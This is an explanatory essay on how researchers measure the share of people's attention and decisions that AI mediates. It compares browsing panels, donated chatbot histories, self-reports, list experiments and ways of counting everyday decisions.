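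Households with exposure one standard deviation above the average were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by December 2024. The exposure measure doesn't show how much of their attention and decision-making AI mediated in 2021, or what they later used ChatGPT for. To study how people used it, the researchers looked at which sites they visited in the half hours around a ChatGPT session. They found that people mostly used it alongside productive activities such as education and job hunting, not entertainment.

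They then used exposure to estimate how ChatGPT changed the rest of people's browsing, comparing households whose 2021 habits made them more or less likely to adopt it. Comparing users with non-users would be misleading, since a household might start using ChatGPT because a child has begun college, which would change its browsing anyway. They estimated that adoption left time on productive sites unchanged but multiplied leisure browsing by about 4.5.

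An effect of that size is hard to believe for a tool that took up a fortieth of its users' browsing time. The method assumes that, without ChatGPT, exposed households' browsing would have changed in the same way as that of similar households with less exposure. But 2021 was a year of remote schooling, and school platforms were among the sites with high scores. As children returned to classrooms, those households might have spent a larger share of their remaining browsing on leisure even without ChatGPT. The researchers controlled for broad browsing habits, age, income and region, which should reduce this problem but may not eliminate it. The adoption figures don't depend on the method's assumption.

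The panel's coverage is a more serious limitation for measuring AI mediation, because it includes only home computers and misses phones, apps and work machines. A list of page addresses can show that someone opened a Google results page, but not whether they read an AI summary at the top. The sample has too many low- and high-income households, which the researchers corrected with weights. The data also end in 2024, before much of the growth in AI use.

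Comscore decides who can use the records. The version that many academics can obtain covers about 50,000 households a year and gives only the main site for each browsing session. Blank and colleagues had the full data, with every page, which let them look more closely at what people did before and after a chat.

### Data donation

Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, people can demand a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them. They can then donate it to researchers. Donation is the only one of the three sources that outsiders can collect without the agreement of the AI company or a market research firm.

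*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee et al., 2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 300 people, half in the United States and half in four European countries. Participants received $5 for their conversations and up to $7 more for a survey and other files. The histories contained 825,000 turns (a turn is a message and its reply) and went back as far as December 2022. Participants had written most of these messages before they heard of the study, so they couldn't have changed them to impress the researchers, as they could with diary entries or answers to random prompts.

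The researchers used a model to classify who was directing each conversation. In 57.1% of turns, ChatGPT hadn't suggested what to do next. In 24.6%, it had made a suggestion that the person didn't follow, and in 18.3%, it had made one that the person did follow. People therefore followed ChatGPT's suggestions about 43% of the time (18.3 ÷ 42.9).

The share of conversations in which people followed at least one suggestion rose from about 11% to almost 50%. Greater compliance may not explain all of the rise. If people followed a suggestion in 18.3% of turns, with each turn independent of the others, they would follow at least one in 33% of two-turn conversations and 70% of six-turn ones. Longer conversations, or a model that makes more suggestions, would raise the share even if people were no more willing to follow each suggestion. Following a suggestion might also mean only accepting ChatGPT's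 offer to put an answer in a table.

Researchers can also use donated records to check a provider's findings. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and classified them using OpenAI's categories. Like OpenAI, they found no long-term growth in "doing". But "expressing" rose from a few percent of conversations to a fifth or more in every country, compared with 11% of messages in OpenAI's study.

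The countries differ, and so do the units of counting. A person might open a conversation by complaining about her landlord, then ask for a letter and five revisions. Counting by message gives one case of expressing and six of doing, while counting by conversation gives a single label, which could be either. Since the unit changes the answer, it would be better to publish both counts.

Donors are not typical users. Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. More than half of Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's participants would not have qualified, because their median was 60 conversations. The mean was 162, which shows how much of a conversation count can come from a few heavy users. These participants, two thirds of them men, were all comfortable with computers because they were recruited through a website for paid online tasks. Neither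 collection includes people who use AI only through WhatsApp, search engines or Google's Gemini.

### From willingness to donation

Many people who agree to donate their data never do. Zhao, Magu and colleagues (2026), in *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data*, cite a study of more than 900 German Facebook users in which about 80% were willing to donate their data, but only about a third of those succeeded in donating it, or roughly 27% of everyone asked. Those who trusted researchers were more likely both to agree and to finish. Another study they cite found that TikTok users were less likely to complete the process than users of YouTube, Facebook or Instagram. This is unfortunate because TikTok's feed is a clear case of AI-selected material.

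A low completion rate biases the results only if people who finish use AI differently from those who don't. Suppose 40% of chatbot users are heavy users, who spend 40 minutes a day on chatbots, and the other 60% spend 5 minutes. The true average is 19 minutes. If 36% of heavy users donate but only 21% of light users do, the overall rate is 27%, as in the German study. Heavy users then make up 53% of donors, and the average among donors is almost 24 minutes, about a quarter too high. Weighting by age and gender would help only to the extent that heavy use is correlated with age or gender. It would help more to ask everyone how often they use chatbots before asking them to donate.

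Zhao and colleagues built CANDOR, a system for collecting sensitive records, partly to give donors more control. Donors choose which services, kinds of data and periods to include. The system removes identifying details, links the records to other measures such as questionnaires, and stores them securely with restricted access. The option to leave out a painful month may persuade some people to take part, but it also creates gaps in the data for periods when they may have relied on a chatbot most.

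How much data researchers need depends on whether they are measuring the share of attention or the share of decisions that AI mediates. Dona, another donation tool, keeps only the times and lengths of people's messages, along with anonymous identifiers, and the text never leaves the donor's browser. A similar tool for chatbots could give a rough estimate of the attention share. It couldn't measure the decision share, because timestamps don't show whether someone asked for a joke or for advice about a lease. For that, donors would have to share the text of their messages, including what they wrote about friends and relatives who never agreed to take part.

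The companies still have some influence, because they decide what an export contains and can change its format without warning. Researchers who study feeds can also use the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets approved researchers request non-public data directly from very large platforms and search engines.

### Messages without a denominator

A person's decision share can't be calculated from one provider's log alone. OpenAI's complete record of Ruth's ChatGPT account would show that she asked about two fridges, but not how many things she chose that day without asking, whether she also consulted Claude, or which fridge she bought.

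Usage logs don't show how many decisions people make in total, so estimating the share that ChatGPT advises on requires a figure from another source. In mid-2025, 700 million people used ChatGPT each week and sent 2.5 billion messages a day, or about 3.6 per user. If 49% of these are asking messages, each user sends about 1.75 of them a day. Hogarth's students made perhaps 55 decisions a day. At that rate, if every asking message concerned a different decision, ChatGPT would have advised on about 3% of a user's decisions. But several messages may concern one decision, many concern none, and a single answer about diet can affect every meal for a month. The estimate is useful mainly as a check on much larger or smaller claims.

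Providers have started to compare their usage data with estimates of how people spend their time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports that data analysis made up 33.7% of researchers' Claude sessions, while Anthropic estimated that it took up 27.6% of their time. Analysis is somewhat over-represented in their use of Claude. The comparison doesn't show how much of their analysis involves Claude, because researchers could produce these same percentages by using it for one hour a month or six hours a day.

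Panels and donations can fill different gaps in a provider's log:

| Missing from one provider's log | Browsing panel | Data donation |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on other sites | Yes, on the monitored computer | Only on services whose records the person donates |
| Use of rival chatbots | Yes, if opened in the browser | Yes, if the person donates each history |
| What the person asked | No, only that she opened the site | Yes, in full |
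| Whether she followed the advice online | Sometimes, from the pages she opened next | Sometimes, from later messages or donated purchase records |
| Choices made offline or without AI | No | No |

If Ruth opened a shop's page for the recommended fridge ten minutes after her chat and went on to the checkout, a panel would contain good evidence that she took the advice. If she came back to ask how to install it, her donated history might contain better evidence. Neither would show whether she had already preferred that fridge. If she never mentioned the fridge again, her history would not show whether she had bought it, bought another or kept the old one.

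The last row of the table matters most for the decision share. No log records that Ruth chose soup over a sandwich without consulting anything, and choices like that make up most of the denominator. Random prompts to participants can sample them. Logs need less supplementing to measure the attention share. A panel that covered phones as well as computers could measure nearly all the time people spend with chatbots and feeds on their own devices, and a time diary could supply the total waking minutes.

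## Whether people can report their own AI use accurately

Time diaries, surveys and random prompts depend on people noticing that they are using AI, remembering it and being willing to say so. Researchers who favour logs doubt that people do this well enough. Only a few studies have compared reports of AI use with records of it, but media researchers have often made the same comparison for phones and social media.

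### Screen time, reported and logged

Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, looked for every study that had measured people's media use through both self-reports and device or company logs. They found 47, which gave them 106 correlations between the two measures.

For the amount of use, the pooled correlation was 0.38. A correlation of 1 would mean that reports rose exactly in step with logged use, and 0 that the two were unrelated. At 0.38, if we pick two people at random, the one who reports more use really does use more about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. (This assumes bell-shaped distributions, and media use is more lopsided than that.)

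Group averages were rarely accurate either. The average report fell within 5% of the logged average in only 3 of 49 comparisons. Of the other 46, half were too high and half were too low. The pooled estimate put reports 21% above the logs, but the 95% interval ran from 6% below to 54% above, so researchers can't correct self-reports simply by dividing them all by 1.21.

Questionnaires about problematic use, such as feeling unable to put the phone down, correlated even more weakly with logged use (0.25). Feeling too dependent on language models is therefore probably weak evidence of heavy use. In the Elon University poll, 39% of users reported feeling this way.

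A study by Junco found a much larger gap between reported and logged use than most studies have. Its 49 students reported spending an average of 145 minutes a day on Facebook, while software on their computers logged 26 (Boyle, Baez and colleagues, 2022, *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use*). The software didn't cover their phones, so phone use may explain some of the difference. The students' answers were far too high on average, but they still gave some indication of who used Facebook most, with a correlation of 0.59 between the reports and the logs (Perez, Garza and colleagues, 2023, *Validated assessment tools for screen media use*).

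To avoid missing use on other devices, Boyle and colleagues tracked 320 new college students on their computers, tablets and phones for two weeks. More students overestimated their time than underestimated it. Some also reported using platforms on which they had logged no time. For example, 289 said they had used Facebook, but only 206 had any recorded use, so at least 83 reported use that wasn't in the logs. However, the tracking worked less well on iPhones and may have missed some use.

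Self-reported and logged social media use were nearly equal on average in a study of 495 American adolescents, *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2025). An app logged their phone use for three weeks, and afterwards they estimated it. Among those with both measures, the logged average for social media was 1.64 hours a day and the reported average was 1.63.

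Many individual answers were still wrong. Compared with the logs, 31% of the adolescents' answers about the past year were too low by at least half an hour a day, and 22% were too high by at least that much. Errors in opposite directions largely cancel out in an average, so a survey can estimate a population's average accurately even when about half of the individual answers are wrong.

The same adolescents reported 2.48 hours of gaming a day, while the app logged 0.52. Poor memory may have little to do with this gap, because the question covered gaming on any device and the app logged only phones, where the adolescents said they did only a third of their gaming. Researchers would create the same mismatch if they compared a person's answer about all her AI use with her ChatGPT history alone.

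### Why short, habitual acts are hard to remember

Similar events blur together in memory, especially when they are mixed with other activities. Parry and colleagues argue that this makes media use particularly hard to report, because it consists largely of brief interactions and people check messages while they eat, work or talk. People estimate the number of these interactions from what they believe about themselves instead of counting them.

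Suppose Ruth's 24 minutes with a chatbot consist of 12 two-minute sessions. If a survey asks for her daily total, she has to estimate both how many sessions she had and how long they lasted. If she forgets four sessions and guesses that the other eight lasted five minutes each, she will report 40 minutes, which is much too high. If she guesses two minutes each, she will report 16, which is much too low.

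People's beliefs about others like them may also affect their estimates of their own AI use. Junco thought that students might have overestimated their time on Facebook because the media portrayed young people as heavy users. Someone who prides herself on making up her own mind could underestimate how much she uses a chatbot.

Asking about a more recent period doesn't always make reports more accurate. In a study of 690 Dutch adults, Araujo and colleagues found that reports of internet use "yesterday" and reports for an average day had the same correlation with logs, 0.29. This study was one of the 29 that Perez and colleagues reviewed. Verbeij and colleagues compared surveys, sampled reports and logs for 125 Dutch adolescents and also found evidence that people judge their own social media time poorly.

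Keeping a diary can make reports of time use much more accurate, at least for activities as long and distinct as watching television. In 1985, Anderson and colleagues filmed families' living rooms to record how much television young children watched. The parents' diaries correlated at 0.84 with the recordings, while their general estimates correlated at only 0.27.

Reporting errors are most misleading when they differ between the groups that researchers want to compare. Perez and colleagues describe a study by Robinson and colleagues in which parents overestimated their child's television time by 4 hours a week if the child had no television in the bedroom, and underestimated it by more than 3 hours if the child had one. If children with bedroom televisions actually watched about 7 hours a week more, their parents' reports would show no difference between the two groups.

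Surveys could distort comparisons of AI use if some groups report their use less accurately than others. In the study of 495 adolescents, each extra point on the vocabulary test was associated with about 4% lower odds of under-reporting social media time. If the same is true of AI, surveys will overstate the gap in use between more and less educated people. Boyle and colleagues found that women's reports were less accurate than men's, and that large errors became more likely with each additional platform a student used. People who switch between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini may also be more likely to make large errors.

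### What people ask chatbots to do

*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of reported and recorded AI use, and it concerns personal questions that have no single right answer. It defines using a large language model (LLM) as an oracle as asking it for a judgment or decision on such a question. For each of four tasks, its typology distinguishes an oracle role from an alternative that leaves more of the judgment to the person.

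| What the person wants | Oracle role | Non-oracle role |
|---|---|---|
| To understand herself or someone else | Interpreter: explains what a friend's message meant | Contextualizer: lists several things it could mean |
| To judge whether something is right or reasonable | Evaluator: decides whether she was unfair | Deliberator: sets out the considerations |
| To choose what to do | Decision-maker: picks a plan for the evening | Strategist: offers several plans |
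| To express herself | Ghost-writer: writes a personal message | Editor: improves her draft |

The typology leaves out factual questions, coding, translation, fiction and tasks for agents. It also leaves out messages in which people describe their feelings without asking for anything, because a classifier can't determine from the text alone whether they want advice.

Cheng and colleagues recruited Americans through Prolific, a website where people do paid research studies. Participants had to use ChatGPT or Claude regularly for personal matters and have had more than 50 conversations with a chatbot. Of the 932 people who started the screening survey, 139 qualified and 52 completed the study. They uploaded their chat histories to a tool that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to label each message, and sent the researchers the labels without the text. The histories contained 140,834 messages from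 December 2022 to August 2026.

The labels are reasonably good but far from perfect. On a test set of 219 messages, the model chose the same label as each of two human experts a little under three quarters of the time. Agreement by chance would have been much lower, because there were nine possible labels, including "not applicable". The experts agreed with each other about as well as they did with the model. The model's main error was labelling too many messages as requests for interpretation.

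For a given person, the odds of treating the model as an oracle in a subjective personal question rose by 40% a year. Someone who did so in half of these questions one year would do so in about 58% the next. People asked more often for interpretations and decisions, and less often for a range of options.

The trend in oracle requests depends on what they are measured against. As a share of all messages, including those about facts or code, they showed no clear change, partly because people asked for less ghost-writing. But people sent about twice as many messages each year, so the number of oracle requests per person grew quickly. In WildChat, the public collection of conversations, oracle requests showed no significant overall trend as a share of either personal questions or all messages.

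Before uploading anything, participants reported which of the eight roles they used AI for and ranked those roles by frequency. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent role. Random guessing would have produced six or seven. Allowing for the small sample, the true proportion in a population like this one is probably no higher than 36%.

Participants mostly underreported their use of AI in oracle roles. When an oracle role was among a person's three most frequent uses, they ranked it in their bottom three or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for non-oracle roles. Across all participants, decision-maker was the most common role in the messages but third in the self-reports, while deliberator was second to last in the messages but second in the self-reports. The pattern held in the most recent six months of messages, so the mismatch didn't arise simply because participants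 described their recent use while the logs covered a longer period.

People under-reported the use in which they ask AI to decide, which makes it hard to estimate the decision share from a survey. They may have forgotten some of this use, but the study's wording may also have affected their answers. It described oracle use as "Tell me what to think or do" and the alternative as "Help me work it out myself", which some people may have preferred because it sounds more admirable. Participants may also have interpreted the roles differently from how the classifier applied them, as the researchers acknowledge. Someone who asks "What should I cook tonight?" may want a few ideas, but the classifier would probably label the question as a request for a decision.

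After answering, participants saw charts of their own use, with examples from their conversations. Of the 52 participants, 92% agreed that the charts were accurate, and 35 expressed surprise. One wrote: "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" When asked about their AI use in general, 25 said it was about right, 23 said they used AI more than they wanted to, and 4 said they used it less than they wanted to. Asked to name one change they would make, 19 said they intended to rely less on AI as an oracle. The study didn't follow participants to see whether they changed. Their agreement with the charts supports the labels to some extent, but people may accept a plausible chart of their own behaviour without being able to check thousands of messages.

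*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments, in which 2,691 people could choose to use AI for simple tasks such as arithmetic and spell-checking. On average, these participants also underestimated how much they used it. The tasks have little to do with life choices, so wounded pride seems a less likely explanation here than in the study of oracles.

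Voncken's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (2025), found that people reported some aspects of their use more accurately than others. It compared survey answers from 24 people with 24 donated ChatGPT histories. Minutes per session and activity on a typical day were similar in the two groups, and the survey group reported only about 2.5 more sessions a week. But short-paragraph prompts were 54 percentage points more common in the survey answers, while one-line prompts were 42 points more common in the histories. The histories also covered a median of four kinds of task, compared with two in the survey.

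Voncken didn't link anyone's answers to their own history, so the discrepancies could partly come from differences between the groups. With 24 people in each group, chance alone could make two percentages differ by up to about 28 points. The differences in prompt length are too large to be explained by chance, but there could be a sizeable error in the reports of time despite the agreement. His results fit what media researchers would expect, since a carefully written request is easier to remember than "make it shorter".

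### Embarrassment

People may remember their AI use and still not admit to it. Social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression, can affect even anonymous surveys. Researchers can test for it with a list experiment. They randomly split respondents into two groups, then give one group three harmless statements and the other the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I have used AI to cheat". Respondents report only how many of the statements are true of them. If the averages are 1.40 and 1.54, then about 14% of people have used AI to cheat, but nobody can tell which ones.

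In *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, Nguyen and Goto (2024) compared a list experiment with direct questions among Vietnamese undergraduates. The list experiment found almost three times as much cheating with AI. Cheating is an extreme case, though, because students may fear punishment if they admit to it, while someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has no reason to hide it.

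Ling, Kale and Imas asked 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago about AI use in general. According to The Hechinger Report, 60% said they used AI tools, but 90% believed the average student did. The University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?* argues that both figures estimate the share of students who use AI, and so should be about equal. The researchers suspect that students conceal their own use out of shame.

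But the two figures could differ even if everyone is honest. If 60% of students use AI, the average student uses it, and every respondent could truthfully say so. Imas recalls in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* that the researchers asked students to think of a representative friend, which students could interpret the same way. Asking what percentage of students use AI would have allowed a fairer comparison.

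Students may also overestimate their peers' AI use, as they often do with heavy drinking. In a second survey, of 98 undergraduates, some said admitting to AI use was like admitting to being lazy or unable to do the work. Their answers make concealment plausible but don't show how much of the 30-point gap it explains.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, combined a list experiment with logs, which helps to separate errors caused by embarrassment from other errors. They randomly assigned 2,500 Prolific workers to either a direct question or a list experiment about whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study on the site. Of those asked directly, 11.3% said yes. The list experiment gave an estimate of 14.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

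The researchers also matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 other Prolific workers, who all used ChatGPT at least weekly, to the times when they were completing studies. By this measure, 68% had used ChatGPT for help at least once. About 63% of the workers in the survey also used ChatGPT weekly. If they behaved like the 408, at least 43% of the whole survey sample (68% of 63%) should have said yes, three times as many as the list experiment found.

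Embarrassment can't easily explain that gap, because the list experiment was supposed to remove its effect. People may have forgotten a single question they asked ChatGPT during a study, or not thought of it as help. The 68% may also be too high. Donors had submitted an average of 1,747 studies each. If the classifier wrongly flagged one submission in 2,000, someone with 1,747 submissions would have a 58% chance of at least one false flag. The researchers checked the classifier against human labels for 100 submissions, too few to rule out such a low error rate.

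*The Social Desirability Atlas* warns that indirect questions can confuse people or make a topic seem more sensitive. They are also less precise. Sehgal and colleagues put four times as many people in the list experiment as in the direct group and still got a wider margin of error. For ordinary AI use, a direct question in a private online survey is probably better, with list experiments kept for uses that respondents might see as cheating. Employees could instead overreport their AI use if their company rewards them for adopting it.

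### When imperfect reports are good enough

Logs contain errors too, as defenders of self-reports point out, so a disagreement between a report and a log doesn't prove that the report is wrong. A tracking app may count time when an app is merely open in the background, or miss a second device. In the 2025 study, 4% of the adolescents who answered questions about the tracking said someone else had used their phone for at least a quarter of the time, and about a fifth said their screen use had changed during the three weeks of tracking. Researchers measuring AI use also have to rely on a classifier to label what the user requested in each message.

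They also argue that a report can be useful without being accurate. In one comparison that Parry and colleagues singled out as an outlier, 45 people reported an average of 73 minutes a day when their logged average was 4, but the correlation between reported and logged use was 0.87. Those reports would be useless for estimating an attention share but good for identifying the heaviest users. If people exaggerated by the same factor every year, the reports would also show whether use was growing.

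The pooled correlation of 0.38 suggests that such good rankings are unusual. Whether reports can track change depends on whether the error stays the same. The equation for mislabelled messages in usage logs also works for misreported choices:

reported share = p × s + (1 − p) × f.

Here p is the true share of choices in which AI played a part, s is the share of those choices that people report as involving AI, and f is the share of all other choices that they mistakenly report as involving AI.

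Say that AI plays a part in 20% of choices, people recognise it in 60% of those, and they falsely report it in 2% of the rest. The survey will find

0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.136, or 13.6%.

If people then learn to recognise AI in search results and shopping sites, so that s rises to 80%, the survey will find

0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.176, or 17.6%.

Reported use has grown by 29%, though AI plays a part in exactly as many choices as before.

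A stable error is much less harmful. If s stays at 60% and f at 2%, each real increase of 10 points appears in the survey as 5.8 points. As the defenders say, the survey gets the direction of change right and understates its size by a constant proportion.

Recognition could also fall, for instance if companies build AI into more products without labelling it. Suppose the true share rises from 20% to 30% while s drops from 60% to 40%. The reported share would be 13.4%, almost the same as before, so the survey would not detect the 10-point rise.

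Surveys can also misstate differences between groups when one group recognises AI more often than another. If AI plays a part in 20% of choices for both graduates and non-graduates, but graduates recognise it 80% of the time and non-graduates 60%, the survey will show 16% for graduates and 12% for non-graduates, a gap that doesn't exist. If AI instead played a part in 27% of non-graduates' choices, the survey would show the two groups as almost equal.

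Researchers who know s and f can recover the true share by rearranging the equation:

p = (reported share − f) ÷ (s − f).

For the first survey, this gives (0.136 − 0.02) ÷ (0.60 − 0.02) = 0.20, and for the second, (0.176 − 0.02) ÷ (0.80 − 0.02) = 0.20. But researchers have to measure s again for each survey. If they applied the old value of 60% to the second survey, they would get 0.156 ÷ 0.58, or 27%, and the correction would make the false trend larger.

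To estimate s and f, researchers could ask some respondents to donate their logs and check each reported choice against them. If they found 200 choices in which AI played a part, and respondents had reported it for 120 of them, the estimate of s would be 60%, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way, assuming the choices are independent. Even if the survey had no sampling error, the corrected share could then be anywhere from about 18% to 23%, but that range is still more informative than the uncorrected 13.6%.

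The donors would have to resemble the other respondents, and their logs would have to cover AI that people don't notice. A ChatGPT history can show that someone forgot a conversation, but not that they overlooked an AI summary in their search results. The correction is therefore much more feasible for chatbots than for AI in general, where s is probably lower and less stable.

### Respondents who answer with AI

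Some people use chatbots to answer surveys, and a chatbot has no information about how much AI the respondent uses unless she provides it. How many people do this depends heavily on where researchers recruit and what they count.

AI use appears to be rare on Prolific. In the logs that Sehgal and colleagues studied, ChatGPT contributed to 7,100 of 712,930 submissions, or 1%, with no detectable increase over three years. The figure could be too low, because most of the people who donated logs also used other chatbots, or too high for Prolific as a whole, because all of them used ChatGPT weekly. The top 5% of workers produced 64% of the assisted submissions. Workers had little reason to stop, since they were paid for all 60 assisted submissions that the researchers could identify in studies whose instructions prohibited AI.

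AI use appears to be much more common on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, than on Prolific. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) gave 250 people on the two sites a survey about drones and privacy. They recorded keystrokes and pasted text, and counted anyone who appeared to have used AI for at least one written answer. The share ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. They couldn't confirm that these people had used AI, but a gap that wide is unlikely to come from detection errors alone. Asking people not to use AI seemed to work on Prolific, where the researchers then detected none. On Mechanical Turk, disabling copy and paste lowered data quality.

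Earlier estimates fall between these extremes. Zhang, Xu and Alvero found that 34% of participants in an online survey admitted to using AI for answers, and Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used AI when asked to summarise a text. These figures are shares of people rather than submissions, and summarising is easy to do with AI, so they don't contradict the finding that AI contributed to 1% of submissions across thousands of studies.

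If AI writes 1% of the responses to a survey of AI use, the result will be off by at most one percentage point, even if all of those responses are wrong. At much higher rates, researchers would have to remove the suspect responses, which would make AI use look less common than it is, because everyone who pastes in a chatbot's answer is an AI user. Suppose 30 of every 100 respondents use AI, and 10 of those 30 let it write their answers. Removing those 10 leaves 20 users among 90 respondents, so the survey would report that 22% of people use AI instead of 30%.

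## What counts as a decision, and as one mediated by AI

Even someone who remembered her day perfectly would struggle to count the decisions she made. Breakfast might be one decision, or several if sitting down, choosing cereal and refusing a second bowl all count. The best-known estimate of daily decisions, more than 200 about food alone, shows how much the answer depends on how researchers divide up the question.

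### Two hundred decisions about food

Wansink and Sobal (2007), in *Mindless Eating*, asked 154 people how many decisions they made about food and drink in a day. As the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The myth of 200 daily food decisions* describes the study, participants gave an average estimate of 14.4, then estimated separately how many decisions they made about when, what, how much, where and with whom to eat at a typical meal. The researchers multiplied these separate estimates by the number of meals, snacks and drinks each person had in a typical day, and the sum averaged 226.7. They took the difference of 212.3 as a sign of decisions that people make "mindlessly".

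An earlier draft of the paper, with 139 participants and slightly different figures, breaks the total down into 102.7 decisions a day from drinks, 82.5 from meals and 46.1 from snacks. These add up to 231, though the draft gives the total as 219. Wansink and Sobal argue that people count choosing a food as a decision but overlook the decisions to start and stop eating. For example, someone who looks over a vending machine and walks away may not think she has made a decision.

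Claassen, Mata and Hertwig (2025), in *The (mis-)measurement of food decisions*, reject the figure. They attribute the gap to the subadditivity effect, the tendency to give higher estimates when asked about the parts of something separately than when asked about the whole. If so, the questionnaire produced the 212.3 extra decisions, and they are not evidence of mindless eating. Wansink, whose study reported the figure, later lost his academic post and had 18 papers retracted, but that study was not one of them.

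A rough calculation supports them. Someone who has three meals, two snacks and six drinks a day eats or drinks 11 times, which at five headings each time gives her 55 places to report a decision. To reach 226.7, she would have to make about four decisions under every heading each time, for example four about where to drink a glass of water.

The decision share depends heavily on how decisions are counted. If a chatbot tells Ruth what to cook for supper and she doesn't use AI for anything else that day, it has played a part in one of 14.4 food decisions (7%) or one of 226.7 (0.4%). The subadditivity effect can also raise the share. A survey that asked separately about AI's part in shopping, cooking, travel and work, but asked only once about the total number of decisions, would probably inflate the numerator more than the denominator.

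Claassen and colleagues think existing theories of decision-making offer little guidance on what to count. They would define food decisions by context and focus on those relevant to a person's goals, such as whether someone who wants to lose weight chooses salad or pasta. This makes each counted decision more meaningful, but two people who eat the same lunch could be counted as making different numbers of decisions because their goals differ.

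### The 35,000 figure

Popular writers often say that adults make 35,000 decisions a day. PBS North Carolina's *How Many Decisions Do We Make In One Day?* repeats the number without a source. In *Nudges*, Fuchs (2019) attributes it to the Cambridge neuropsychologist Barbara Sahakian, then adds that the true number might be 20,000, or much higher. The blog post *Do we really make 35,000 'remotely conscious' decisions per day?* (Joyful Public Speaking, 2022) traces the number to a 2015 article by Joel Hoomans, who cited "various internet sources" and a 2013 book that Sahakian wrote with Jamie Nicole LaBuzetta.

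None of these writers describes how anyone counted the decisions. Making 35,000 decisions in 898 waking minutes would mean making one every 1.5 seconds, so the number is useless as a denominator for calculating the share of decisions that AI mediates.

### Pauses on video and dilemmas in writing

Researchers can observe people instead of asking them how many decisions they make. Oraee (2021), in *It's Like a Continuum of Explicitness*, asks whether a person who takes the lift has decided to take it, and whether she then decides to press the button. Young adults wore miniature cameras at eye level on typical days and later discussed the recordings. They described consciously choosing a result and then following a familiar sequence of actions to get it. Decisions felt explicit to varying degrees, so any cut-off between decisions and habits is partly arbitrary.

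A later doctoral thesis, *Micro Decision-Making in everyday life* (Oraee, 2024), used this method to count decisions. It drew on about 50 hours of video from 51 British adults cooking, cleaning, commuting or shopping. Participants helped to code more than 2,700 breaks in their activity (pauses, hesitation or scanning) and connected about 84% of them with a decision. That is roughly 45 decisions an hour, or one every 80 seconds, which is ten times the rate implied by Hogarth's text messages to students.

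Both rates could be right, because the video records choices as small as which knife to use, while a text message mostly records larger ones, such as whether to cook. At 45 an hour, Ruth would make about 720 decisions in her 16 waking hours, and four that involved AI would be 0.6% of them. The video method has the advantage that a visible event marks each decision and the person confirms it. But someone who has just watched herself hesitate may be inclined to call the hesitation a decision, and the interviews take too long for a large sample.

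*Computational analysis of 100 K choice dilemmas* (Bhatia, van Baal and colleagues, 2025) uses a much coarser unit, a written problem with exactly two options. The researchers used a language model to find such problems in Reddit advice forums and extract the options, with three drawbacks and three benefits of each. In a check of 100 posts, people judged 96% of the extracted options accurate. The researchers also collected dilemmas from a survey sample that resembled the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. Considerations such as money and family came up about as often in those dilemmas as in the main Reddit forum.

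This unit suits chat logs, since a model could search them for messages that set out two options. But it can't be used to estimate the denominator of the decision share. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that their collection leans towards difficult, high-stakes choices and that people rarely ask a forum what to have for breakfast. The posts also come from people who wanted advice, so they would be a poor guide to how often people decide without it.

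### Ruth's twenty choices

Suppose Ruth noted 20 choices on her invented day. She asked a chatbot for advice on three of them and followed it on two. She left one, the trip, to an agent. Four were videos she picked from a recommended feed, and she made the other 12 without AI, as far as she noticed. Her decision share could then be any of the following:

| What counts as mediated | Choices | Decision share |
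|---|---|---|
| AI settled the matter: she followed its advice or left the choice to it | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| She consulted AI or delegated to it | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| The same, plus picks from the feed | 8 of 20 | 40% |
| The same, with the agent's 12 sub-choices counted singly | 19 of 31 | 61% |

Even the first row may overstate AI's role, since Ruth may already have favoured what the chatbot recommended. If a choice counts as settled by AI only when she never made it herself, only the trip qualifies and the share is 5%.

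In the last row, the trip counts as 12 choices, including the outbound flight, the seat, the hotel and the cancellation terms. This raises the numerator from 8 to 19 and the denominator from 20 to 31. Ruth's day is the same, but the agent left a record of its steps, while there is no record of her choosing where to have lunch, what to order and whether to have bread. If researchers divided each of the 20 choices into 12 parts, and AI's role were the same in each part as in the whole, the share would return to 40%.

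Agent logs could therefore raise the measured share just because they are detailed. But treating the trip as one choice may understate what Ruth handed over, because she might have listed the flight and the hotel separately if she had booked them herself. A fair compromise would be to ask other people to book similar trips and list their choices, then use the average number of choices for the agent. If that average were four, Ruth's share with feeds would be 11 of 23, or 48%.

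OpenAI's categories (asking, doing and expressing) and the oracle typology don't solve the problem either, because they classify Ruth's requests, not what she did with the answers.

### Should recommended feeds count?

The jump from 20% to 40% comes entirely from four videos. The argument for counting them is that a recommender system selects the few options people see out of thousands or millions, and they can't choose a video they are never shown. Counting these videos doesn't require broadening the definition of AI mediation, and it treats a chatbot that suggests three films the same way as a home page that displays 30.

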